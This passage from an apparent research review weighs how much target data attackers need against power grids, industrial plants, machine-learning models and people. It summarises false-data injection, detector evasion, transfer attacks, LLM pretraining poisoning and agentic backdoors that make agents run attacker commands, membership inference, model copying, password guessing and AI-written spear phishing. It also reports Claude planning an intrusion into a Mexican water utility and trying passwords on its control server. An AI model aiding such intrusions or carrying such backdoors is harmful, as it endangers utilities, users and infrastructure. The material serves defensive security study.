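The method has two limits. First, the false readings can stray from normal only as far as the alarm threshold allows, so a stricter alarm, or a plant that normally runs far from its danger zone, may leave too little room to do harm. This limit corresponds to the tolerance δ in the simple plant, but this system is too complicated for a formula. Second, the attack worked through one controller. Coordinating several attacks at once would require messages over the plant's network between machines that don't normally communicate, which would look suspicious.

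Later researchers often used published records of the Singapore plants instead of collecting their own. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) lists several studies that used the public attack data to build attacks tailored to particular detectors. It also generates new attack patterns from a limited set of recorded ones. These results show what an attacker could do with good data about a plant, but the researchers did not have to steal that data.

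### Learning a power grid from its measurements

The grid attacks in the previous section assumed that the attacker knows the matrix linking the grid's state to its measurements. Subspace methods remove most of that assumption. They use the equation

z = Hx + e,

where x is the state of the grid, z is the list of measurements, e is noise, and H is the matrix.

A grid has more meters than state variables, so its measurements have to agree with one another. In a toy grid with one state variable, x, and two meters, suppose the first meter shows 2x and the second shows x. Apart from noise, the first reading is always twice the second. Anyone who records the pairs (4, 2), (6, 3) and (10, 5) can see this without knowing what x is or how the wires run. That person can then forge a pair that looks genuine, such as (8, 4), and avoid one that doesn't, such as (8, 5).

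Grid operators check their measurements in the same way. Their software finds the state that fits the readings best, and raises an alarm if the remaining errors are too large. Suppose the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change to the state. The operator then receives

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e,

which is what the meters would have shown if the state really had been x + c. The remaining errors are the same as before, so the check finds nothing.

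To do this, the attacker needs only the set of all readings that H can produce, not H itself. This set is called a subspace, and in the toy grid it is a straight line. The attacker can estimate it from past measurements because real changes in the grid move the readings along the subspace, while only noise moves them off it. If x has a variance of 1 and the noise in each meter has a variance of 0.01, the variance of the toy grid's readings is about 500 times as large along the line as across it. On a large grid, the attacker computes the covariance matrix of the measurements and keeps the directions with the most variance.

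*Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) tested this on simulated grids with 14 and 118 nodes. An attacker who had learned from 1,000 snapshots distorted the operator's estimate about as much as one who knew H exactly. The simulation used the full non-linear power system equations, although the attacker's method assumes the simpler linear ones. On the larger grid, the attacker needed to observe only about 2% of the sensors.

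The 2% figure assumes that the attacker can find a small group of sensors that is sufficient by itself, which takes some knowledge of the grid's layout and of where the sensors are. The attacker must also be able to change enough of the measurements, not just read them. On the 14-node grid, that meant changing 14 sensors. A second version of the attack needed only seven, because it made seven uncompromised meters look faulty so that the operator's software would discard them.

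At five-minute intervals, an intruder would need at least three and a half days to collect a thousand snapshots, which is a short time if no one has noticed the intrusion.

Kim and colleagues conclude that keeping a grid's engineering data secret is not enough to protect the grid. They recommend encrypting measurements and restricting who can read them, as well as preventing attackers from altering them, which was the focus of most earlier defences.

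### Attacks that need little target data

Attackers have other ways of making up for missing information. In 2016, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine's power company with malware that researchers named CRASHOVERRIDE, causing a short blackout in Kyiv. The malware searched the control network and guessed device names by trying many possibilities. But two of its components relied on information from the hackers' first attack on Ukraine's grid a year earlier, and the hackers had to place the searching components in the right parts of the network by hand. The malware also tried but failed to disable the grid's protection devices, and the blackout did no lasting damage.

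General engineering knowledge can be enough to destroy equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, which summarises a review by the security company Kaspersky of attacks in the second quarter of 2026, describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who overrode valves in the refrigeration system. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and ruined them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The intruder had to understand refrigeration, but there is no sign that they needed months of the plant's records to do so. By contrast, the developers of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, did not write the function for opening a valve, and an error in the code made the malware delete itself.

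Hiding an attack can take even less information than carrying it out. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested four published detectors that learn a plant's normal behaviour from its data. Their attacker alters the readings on their way from the controllers to the historian, where the detector would usually sit, and knows neither the physics of the plant nor the detector's threshold. It has three ways to replace the real readings:

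- a constant value, equal to the sensor's average;
- random values with the sensor's usual average and spread;
- a recording of earlier readings.

Three of the four detectors failed against such forgeries. In some cases, a constant value alone was enough to stop the detector from flagging any attack readings.

The attacker still has to eavesdrop on some readings to compute an average, but the constant forgery reduces them to one number per sensor. Anyone looking at a graph of the readings would notice that a sensor's value had stopped changing, and Erba and Tippenhauer say that people could detect their forgeries. The detectors missed them because they did not properly check whether the sensors agreed with each other, whether the readings changed plausibly over time, and whether their statistics looked normal. The fourth detector resisted the forgeries because of the properties it checked.

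If a plant's detector is weak, keeping sensor readings secret does little to stop an attacker from hiding an attack. Secrecy becomes more valuable as the detector improves, because an attacker who has to match the relations between dozens of sensors needs much more data than one who can send a flat line. An owner with a limited budget might do better to fix the detector first.

### What intruders took in 2025 and 2026

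Real intruders are now collecting the kind of data these experiments used. Dragos, an industrial cyber-security company, reported in February 2026 that a group it calls VOLTZITE had reached engineers' workstations at US pipeline operators. The group extracted configuration files and alarm data, and investigated what would make a process shut down. A second group, AZURITE, took network diagrams, alarm data and process information from companies in the United States, Europe, Australia and Asia. Dragos believes AZURITE will use this data to develop attacks. A third, KAMACITE, scanned US industrial devices from March to July 2025, covering whole control loops from the operators' screens to the motor drives.

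According to Help Net Security, a group that US agencies link to Iran has been using manufacturers' own software to connect to exposed controllers in American water and energy systems since at least March 2026. The intruders copied project files, which contain a controller's programming, and changed the figures on operators' displays.

Dragos says in its full report, quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, that this work removes "the last practical barrier" between access and physical damage. Attacks have not yet borne out this strong claim. The same article cites a count of only 57 cyber-attacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025. The count may lag behind the threat, since it would not include groups that are still studying a plant. Many owners would not notice these groups either. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026)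 estimates that only 30% of industrial networks have the monitoring to see what is happening on them.

When Dragos announced these findings, it did not mention that any of the groups had fitted a model to the stolen data. An experienced engineer can work out what triggers a shutdown by reading an alarm list, without using a model. The thefts show that attackers value process data and could attempt a learning-based attack, but not that anyone has carried one out against a working plant.

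In the best-documented industrial intrusion involving AI, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, including the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. The attacker had the help of two general-purpose commercial models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, which draws on more than 350 files recovered from the attacker, Claude planned much of the intrusion and wrote the tools for it, while GPT processed the stolen data.

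The attacker got deep into the utility's office network in January 2026. While surveying the network, Claude found a server that links it to the control systems, identified the server's purpose, and singled it out as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them on the server. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

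Dragos does not report that any model was trained on the utility's plant data, and the attacker apparently never got far enough to collect any. The intrusion relied on public manuals and ordinary hacking techniques and failed because of a good password, so hiding the data historian would have made no difference. Dragos judged that the models made the attack faster but added no new way of attacking industrial systems.

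Even so, the case weakens part of Cary and Cebul's caveat. They expected a lack of industrial expertise to keep most attackers out, but here a commercial model supplied some of that expertise within hours to someone who appeared to have none. As engineering knowledge becomes easier to obtain, a plant's own data will make up more of what outsiders still lack, and the data in its historian will become more valuable to attackers who could not have used it in 2020.

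## Attacks on machine-learning models

Several detectors in the previous section learned normal behaviour from a plant's own data. Many filters that block malicious software, spam and faked videos also learn from examples. An attacker can fool such a model with an altered input, corrupt its training, find out whose records it learned from, or copy it. Keeping the training data secret hinders some of these attacks much more than others.

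### Fooling a model by practising on a surrogate

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, for example by changing a faked photograph slightly until a detector accepts it as real. Where training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and looks for a small change to the input, δ, that makes

ℓ(y, x + δ, w)

as large as possible, where x is the original input and y is the right answer. In image experiments, a common rule is that no colour value may change by more than 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. The computation needs the parameters w. An attacker who doesn't have them uses a surrogate's parameters, ŵ, and relies on transfer.

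In most early experiments, researchers trained the surrogate and the target on the same data, which real attackers can seldom do. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) measured how well attacks work when the data differ. They gave both models the same architecture (arrangement of layers) and varied how many classes (kinds of object) and training images the models had in common. They measured success by the fall in the target's accuracy. The table shows how strongly success was correlated with each kind of overlap. A value of 1 would mean that success rose in step with overlap, and a negative value means that success tended to fall as overlap rose.

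| Image collection | Shared images | Shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 kinds, larger images) | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-10, attacks worked better when the two models shared no images than when they shared all of them. Richards and colleagues could not explain the reversals. On the two datasets with 100 classes, results varied more between repeated runs when the models shared few classes. This variation matters to an attacker who can't query the target and expects the defender to react after one failed attempt, because they need to know the odds of success beforehand.

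They then changed the attack to ignore a random selection of the surrogate's classes at each step, so that it could not depend on any one of them. With this version, the number of shared classes hardly mattered, and the attack succeeded more often when more images were shared. Some of the odd results therefore came from the attack method rather than the data.

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, varied the source of the data as well. They collected photographs for three tasks (telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women), once through Google and once through Bing, and ran about 13,000 tests. Attacks worked best when the surrogate and target models had the same architecture, whichever search engine supplied the images, and largely failed when the architectures differed.

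Their evidence on the source of the data is more limited. In the men-and-women task, surrogates trained on Bing images worked better against targets trained on Google images than Google-trained surrogates did against Bing-trained targets. In the cats-and-dogs task, the direction made little difference. These results show that the choice of data can matter, but they don't measure how much an attacker loses by lacking the target's own data.

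Class balance had a clearer effect. When the target was trained on four pictures of women for every picture of a man, the best attack reliably made it mistake men for women, regardless of the balance of the surrogate's data. Making it mistake women for men was very hard. This favours real attackers, who usually want something rare, such as a malicious file, to pass as something common.

Alecci and colleagues also tried alterations that need neither a surrogate nor any data, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black square. These beat a surrogate-based attack in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly where the surrogate had the wrong architecture.

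Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, found a much larger benefit from holding the real training data. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model, each on its own data, and send only model updates. The attackers in this study took part honestly, kept their share of the data, and later used it to train a surrogate model.

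Li and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images among 100 participants, 500 images each. With data from only three participants and a strong attack method, more than 80% of the images that fooled the surrogate also fooled the shared model. With one participant's data, a weaker method succeeded about 3% of the time. That rose to 36% when they started from a model pretrained on a large public image collection and added altered copies of the images they held. So general data can make up for much of the missing target data, just as a pretrained language model can for someone forging an email.

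Li and colleagues found that surrogates did worse when trained on other images from the same distribution, or on CIFAR-100, than when trained on the real data. A surrogate trained on a fifth of the real data reached a success rate of about 90%, but one trained on all of it reached only 72%. Li and colleagues suspect that once a surrogate has enough data, the remaining difference between it and its target lies in how the two were trained. When they trained the surrogate by federated learning, as the target had been, its success rate kept rising with more data, up to 99%.

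The three studies disagree about overlap partly because they compared different things. Alecci and colleagues gave every surrogate plenty of suitable images, so their results could not show the effect of having too little data. Li and colleagues started with very little data, where each real record matters more.

### Newer tests of the same question

In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested attacks by someone who has none of the target model's training data. The target models were trained on ImageNet, a public collection of images showing 1,000 kinds of object. The researchers downloaded about two million other images by searching Flickr and Google for the same object names, and trained surrogate models on at most 25 kinds. For comparison, they used surrogates trained on ImageNet. The table gives the fall in the targets'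 accuracy, in percentage points, for three combinations of surrogates.

| Surrogates used together | No shared data (best result) | Same data and classes |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| Four, including two of the VGG type | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Four, including two of the ResNet type | 61.0 | 71.9 |

Attackers without the target's data did 4 to 11 points worse, though part of that loss may have arisen because their surrogates recognized fewer kinds of object. A single surrogate that recognized only two kinds did 20.5 points worse. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the threat by letting attackers use the target's data. Their results also show that the threat remains without it, at least for photographs of everyday objects, which anyone can download, whereas a bank's fraud records have no public substitute.

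*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested attacks on five detectors of faked faces. When surrogate and target had different architectures, the best attack succeeded on 89.8% of images from one video collection and 66.7% of images from another. All the surrogates and targets were trained on the first collection, so the test does not show whether an attacker can succeed without the defender's kind of data.

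Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated the factors by training 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They used each detector as a surrogate against all the others. They ran AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and CW-EOT, which rotates and shifts the image and adds noise to it while computing the adversarial change, so that the change still works under slightly different conditions. The table shows how many percentage points each shared feature added to the success rate when the other features stayed the same.

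| Surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |

How much the training data matters therefore depends on the attack, which may explain some of the disagreement among the earlier studies. Missing data could harm detection more than these figures suggest, because all five training sets drew on the same face collection. Mamede and colleagues also trained each detector only once, so they could not measure how much of the variation was due to chance.

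Pretraining had a large effect under both attacks. Many developers start from a public pretrained model and adapt it with private data. An attacker can start from the same public model, and keeping the private data secret will not prevent that.

On average, an attack prepared on one of the other detectors succeeded only 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues also measured how often at least one version of an image fooled the target, using every surrogate that had neither the target's architecture nor its complete set of fakes. The rate was 64.5% of the fakes. This is an upper limit, since the attacker needs 60 or more versions of each image and doesn't know in advance which one will work. An attacker who can keep trying and see the results can approach this limit, while the success rate for a single attempt is much closer to the averages.

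### Planting examples in the training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker slips harmful examples into the target model's training data. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which makes the model do what the attacker wants when its input contains a particular trigger and behave normally otherwise.

Knowing the training set can help an attacker corrupt a model with false records. Suppose an engineer fits the rule for pump speed and pressure to 10,000 honest records, and an attacker adds 100 false ones. All the records are used to fit the same two numbers, a and b, and the false ones make up about 1% of them. An attacker who has seen the honest records knows where they are sparse, perhaps at very high speeds, and can put the false ones there, where few honest records offset them and each has more influence on the slope.

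Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of the training data that an attacker tampers with. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) cites an experiment on a malware filter in which tampering with 1% of the training data let 97% of specially marked malicious files pass as harmless. If the percentage determines whether an attack works, an attacker has to know roughly how large the training set is, and a very large one is almost safe. For a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), poisoning one-tenth of a percent would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

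Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that the share of training data that is poisoned can be the wrong measure. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using more data for larger models, as is usual. To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which the phrase was followed by gibberish.

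The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

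A likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so the model learns nothing from it about how to respond to the trigger. Almost none of that text counteracts the attacker's documents, unlike in the pump example, where every accurate record counteracts the false ones. The attacker therefore needs only a way to get a few hundred documents into the training set, not a copy of it or an estimate of its size.

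Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors remain after the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They also tried a backdoor that made the model switch to German, and further training on clean text weakened it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour through the whole training process. Their backdoor makes an AI agent run the attacker's program on the user's computer. The attacker they assume can only add documents to the pretraining data, and knows nothing about the clean data, the model or its later training. The researchers trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with up to 0.1% of the data replaced by poison, and then turned them into agents using only clean data.

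The backdoor still worked. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest (600 million). A trigger made of rare symbols was much less effective, at 10.5% in the largest model.

An attacker who writes poison that imitates conversations cannot know which conversation format the developer will use. The researchers reduced this disadvantage by using ordinary prose that stated the harmful rule as a fact. This prose did not depend on the format, and it was more effective than the imitated conversations in most of their tests.

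In this experiment, 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues report that success in the largest model stayed above zero at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study. But a success rate above zero can still be far below 92.7%, so a few hundred documents may be enough for a simple backdoor but too few for a reliable complex one.

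The clean data can also affect an attack in ways that an outsider can't foresee. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) examines fine-tuning that gives a model the hidden habit of answering Michael in German. Over a wide range of poison quantities, the habit appeared only if the training set also contained clean examples. For Qwen3-8B, that range ran from about 500 to more than 100,000 poisoned examples. Too much clean data could also prevent the habit. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned it from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. But in runs with 1,500 poisoned examples, the attack kept working with up to 400,000 clean ones. An attacker who can't see the training set can allow for this uncertainty by adding more poison than the minimum.

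Even an attacker who doesn't need to know anything about the training set has to work to get documents into it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text posted in a web page's comments has a 0.13% chance of reaching a language model's training data after collection and filtering. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would therefore have to post on about 190,000 pages (250/0.0013). The paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages and describes this as feasible with automated commenting.

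Keeping the training set secret does little to stop poisoning of a model that learns from the public web. The developer has to control what enters the set. A company that trains on its own records is better protected, because an outsider must first gain write access to them. Read access alone would help an attacker choose false records but not insert them.

### Finding out whose records a model learned from

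In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's scan, and wants to know whether a hospital trained its model on it. Models often do better on examples they were trained on, so a confident answer suggests that the scan was in the training data. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model also answers confidently on easy scans it has never seen.

To tell whether a record was in the target model's training data, the attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target but whose training data the attacker knows exactly. A likelihood-ratio test uses them in four steps.

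1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's and trains many shadow models on random parts of it, including the scan in about half of them.
2. The attacker records how confidently each shadow model gives the right answer for the scan.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the scan and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. The attacker queries the target with the scan, gets a score s, and computes

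Λ = p(s | scan included) / p(s | scan left out).

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the scan was in the training data. If the two curves have means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

ln Λ = (μ₁ − μ₀)(s − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2) / σ².

Suppose the scores average 4 with the scan and 2 without it, with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3, halfway between them, gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. A score of 4 gives ln Λ = 2, so it is about 7.4 times as likely if the scan was included as if it was not.

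A ratio of 7.4 may still not be enough to show that a scan was in the training data. If only one in a hundred of the scans the attacker is checking was in that data, this ratio raises the probability for a given scan from 1% to about 7%. The attacker learns something reliable only about records that the target responds to very differently after training on them, such as an unusual scan that the model more or less memorised. Differential privacy protects people by limiting this ratio.

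The attacker can train shadow models without the target's own training data, but needs similar data. Suppose the attacker's data comes from a hospital where such scans are rare. This scan would then be harder for the shadow models, and its score might average 2 across the models trained with it and 0 across those trained without it. The attacker would therefore set the dividing line at 1 instead of 3. But the target's scores for scans outside its training data still average 2, so the attacker would wrongly conclude that 84% of such scans were in the training data, compared with 16% using the correct line.

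An attacker can detect this error by querying the target with records that can't have been in its training data, such as records created after the model was trained. Mismatched data is therefore a bigger obstacle when the defender also restricts queries.

The test is harder to use on large language models for two reasons. An attacker who wants 50 shadow models of the same size has to pay for 50 training runs. Also, a single document among billions changes the model very little, and the model may train on it only once, as Hu and colleagues' models did. In the scan example, the two averages are two standard deviations apart, and guessing from the halfway line is right 84% of the time if half the scans were included. If the averages were only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, it would be right 54% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Text that appears many times in the training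 data leaves a stronger trace, and models can sometimes repeat it word for word.

### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can query a model may not need its training data. Suppose a company sells predictions from its pump rule. A customer who asks for the pressure at two different speeds can work out the constants a and b from the answers, and so obtain the whole rule without seeing any of the records it was fitted to.

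An attacker has to query a neural network far more times, but each answer still provides a labelled example to train on. Richards and colleagues point out that each answer also carries some information about the target's entire training set, so they distinguish an attacker with query access from one who has to guess what the target learned from.

An attacker who copies a model by querying it needs inputs to send. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model-stealing research, reports that inputs from a domain similar to the target's make copying much more effective. It also finds that researchers define the attacker's data inconsistently. Some use "original data" to mean the exact training set, while others use it for anything from the same distribution. Researchers also often don't specify whether the attacker could have found the data in public. These gaps make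 it hard to say how much a given amount of target data reduces the number of queries an attacker needs.

In data-free extraction, the attacker has no suitable inputs and has a program invent them. One neural network, the generator, produces inputs. The attacker sends them to the target and trains the copy to give the same answers. The generator then changes its inputs to find ones on which the copy and the target still disagree, and the cycle repeats. In symbols, with f for the target, f̂ for the copy and G for the generator, the attacker looks for

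min over f̂, max over G, of the average of |f(G(z)) − f̂(G(z))|,

where z is a list of random numbers from which the generator makes each input. The inputs may look like noise to a person. They only have to draw informative answers from the target.

Attackers usually need many more queries with invented inputs than with real ones, but choosing the inputs well reduces the number. Jalwana and colleagues compared two ways of making images to send to a target. Simple mixtures of two photographs, at 100,000 per class, improved their attack by about 3.5 points over using no queries. Images altered to lie close to the boundary between two of the target's classes improved it by 5.1 points with a tenth as many images. The attackers on chips described in an earlier section also needed less data when they could choose the challenges.

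Li and colleagues directly compared queries with stolen data. It took 500 queries to replace one participant's images. For the same number of images, queries worked slightly better than the basic version of their attack, but worse than the version in which they also trained the surrogate by federated learning. They note that many services charge for queries or watch for suspicious ones, whereas a participant who behaves honestly during training gives the defender nothing to detect.

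Training one large language model on another's answers is called distillation. Developers use it openly to make smaller versions of their own models, and a competitor can use it to copy abilities that cost someone else a great deal to develop. The copier learns from the answers the company sells, so the company can't withhold them from paying customers as it can its training data. It can limit how many answers each customer gets, much as the server rationed the chips' responses, but a copier might get around the limit by opening many accounts.

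A company can also make each answer less informative. A filter that returns only "safe" or "malicious" reveals at most one bit per query, while one that returns a score from 0 to 255 can reveal up to eight. Someone copying the model needs more queries if the filter returns only the label, but honest customers also lose the score, which some may need to decide which files a person should check.

### Breaking in early

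For some targets, attackers have neither data nor query access. Outsiders can't buy a military network's intrusion detector, for instance, or test files against it. Hoffman argued in 2021 that such defences could push states to break into each other's networks long before any planned attack.

Hoffman argues that an attack prepared on a surrogate model is less certain to work than one based on full knowledge of the target. Probing the real system could reveal the attacker, and some defences, such as those that rearrange a network during an attack, can be observed only from inside. Hoffman concludes that the best way to learn enough may be to break into the defender's training environment and steal the training data or the model itself. An intruder there could also plant a backdoor for later use.

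The "chicken vs egg" dilemma is weaker here because training may take place at a contractor or rely on an open-source project, outside the network the model will protect.

Experiments since 2021 support the point about reliability. Mamede and colleagues' surrogates usually failed when used alone, and Richards and colleagues' results were hard to predict when the attacker's data differed from the target's. A criminal who sends a million emails can tolerate this unreliability, but a state that expects one chance in a crisis can't. Repeated attempts improve the attacker's odds. Hoffman quotes a calculation by CrowdStrike's chief scientist that an attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99% chance of beating a detector that catches 99% of attacks. The calculation assumes that each try has the same independent chance of success and that the defender does not respond to earlier tries.

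Other evidence limits how widely the argument applies. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber used publicly accessible information to defeat a commercial antivirus model made by Cylance. They found strings of characters that the model associated with harmless files. When they added these strings to a sample of 384 malicious files, the model passed 84% of them. Cylance disputed that this was a universal bypass and said it had fixed the flaw. An attacker can study a copy of any defence that is on sale at leisure, without breaking in. Hoffman also expects attackers to avoid machine-learning defences entirely where they can, for instance by stealing a password.

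Hoffman presents the forecast as a possible worst case, in which states come to depend on machine learning to defend their networks and nobody finds a general fix for its weaknesses. Early intrusions could then make a crisis more dangerous, because a state that finds an intruder among its training data can't tell whether the intruder is gathering information or preparing an attack. To avoid this, a state has to guard its own training systems and those of its contractors as closely as the finished defence.

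## Attacks on people: passwords, messages and voices

Much of the data about people is already in circulation, whereas an attacker may have to break into a military network to learn about its intrusion detector. Criminals trade billions of leaked passwords, employers publish staff pages, and many people post videos of themselves speaking. Attackers can also use models that have learned the usual patterns of passwords, emails and speech from millions of other people. They then need only details specific to the victim, such as an old password, a job title or a few seconds of speech.

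### Passwords

A password-guessing program tries the most likely passwords first. Without information about the victim, it can only start with the most popular ones. *Beyond Credential Stuffing* (Pal, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 1.4 billion leaked pairs of email addresses and passwords. The most popular password was "123456", but only 0.9% of users had chosen it.

An old password helps because many people reuse their passwords or change them only slightly. Pal and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the changes. They took 144 million pairs of similar passwords, each pair from one person, and described the difference between the two as a series of edits that insert, delete or replace a character. For an old password w̃, the model gives a new password w the probability

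P(w | w̃) = P(τ₁ | w̃) × P(τ₂ | w̃, τ₁) × … × P(τₜ | w̃, τ₁, …, τₜ₋₁),

where τ₁ to τₜ are the edits that turn w̃ into w, and the last one means "stop here". Suppose the model expects 10% of people whose old password was "password1" to replace the "1" with "!", and 60% of those to change nothing else. Then "password!" gets a probability of 6%. The program ranks its guesses by these probabilities.

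Pal and colleagues tested this on 100,000 users whose current password differed from the leaked one. The table shows the share of passwords guessed.

| Attacker's method | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of popular passwords | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| One old password and hand-written rules | 5.8% | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| One old password and the trained model | 9.9% | 13.1% | 15.8% |

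With two or more old passwords, the model's success rate within 1,000 guesses rose to 23%. In a separate test that included people who reuse passwords unchanged, the rate was 48.3% with one old password, mostly because 40% of the target passwords were identical to the leaked ones.

The trained model beat the hand-written rules even with only ten guesses. It had learned beforehand from other people's passwords, so it didn't need to learn from failed attempts on the victim's account.

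Knowing an old password helps an attacker less when the attacker can make many guesses. It made the attack six times as successful with 10 guesses but only three times as successful with 1,000. The trend suggests that a list of popular passwords would work better beyond about 100,000 guesses. An attacker who has stolen a website's file of scrambled passwords can test billions of guesses without logging in, so keeping old passwords secret would do little to stop that attack.

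The method also worked on real accounts at Cornell University, where it guessed the passwords of 8.4% of 15,665 active accounts that appeared in public breaches, although the university already had defences against the reuse of leaked passwords. Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues (2023) tried leaked passwords and their variants at another university, and guessed the passwords of 32.0% of the accounts they could match to a university email address in breach data covering twenty years.

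Newer models are better at guessing a user's other passwords from a leaked one. Li and Wang (2026), in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, guessed the passwords of 25.40% of ordinary users and 10.26% of security-conscious ones within 100 attempts, again counting only passwords that differed from the leaked one. Their model looks up how other people made similar changes, which helps it guess quite different passwords, such as "Bear11" from "Shark0301". These rates come from different test data than the 13.1% in the table. When all the models were tested on the same data, the new model's success rate was on average 55% higher than those of five earlier models, including the one by Pal and colleagues.

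Attackers can also guess a password without knowing an old one. Zou, An and Wang (*Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, 2025) adapted general language models to password guessing. Using only personal details, their system guessed between 12.54% and 31.63% of ordinary users' passwords within 100 attempts. Tang, Peng and colleagues (*MDIGuess*, 2026) combined personal details with old passwords and general breach data, and guessed 35.14% of passwords on average within 1,000 attempts. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that a language model could also collect the personal details, for instance from social media. Glimpsing someone type can help too, since Zou, Wang and Duan (*Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character*, 2026) found that knowing a single character of the password doubles the success rate.

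Pretraining on ordinary text accounts for part of this progress. People build passwords from words, names and dates, and *PassGPT+* (2026) reports that a model pretrained this way guesses passwords significantly better than one trained only on passwords. But an attacker still needs a large set of other people's passwords to train on, which old breaches provide. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) found that three small language models without special training on passwords struggled to guess them from names, birth dates and hobbies.

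### Phishing messages

A phishing message is meant to trick its recipient into opening a harmful link or giving away information. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to the recipient. Doing this for a large group used to take hours of research and writing.

Early language models were only moderately good at writing phishing emails. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on links in emails written by GPT-4. The rates were 19% to 28% for ordinary phishing emails and 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using rules for making messages believable.

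A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found no difference between model and expert. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and divided them into four groups. For one group, an AI system searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. In that group 54% clicked, compared with 12% in the control group, which received an edited spam email about a research seminar.

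This gap doesn't measure the effect of personal detail, because the emails also differed in subject and style. Human experts sent everyone in another group the same offer of a research collaboration, changing little more than the name, and 54% clicked on that too. This suggests that the personal detail contributed little, and that knowing the recipients were students and researchers was apparently enough. However, each group had only about 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

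*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, run as part of a German university's security training. The researchers searched the web for the email addresses of 7,741 employees and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. Small language models running on the researchers' own hardware then wrote personalised emails to 3,310 of these people, for about three cents each. Most other employees received one of two generic emails.

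About 10% of recipients clicked on the personalised emails and 3.9% on the generic ones, so Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. But most people who got a generic email had no public information online, and they clicked on generic emails less often than people who had some (3.6% against 5.9%). The researchers also sent generic emails to a random sample of people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails.

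| Public information about the recipient | Personalised email | Generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| A medium amount | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| All three groups | 10.4% | 5.9% |

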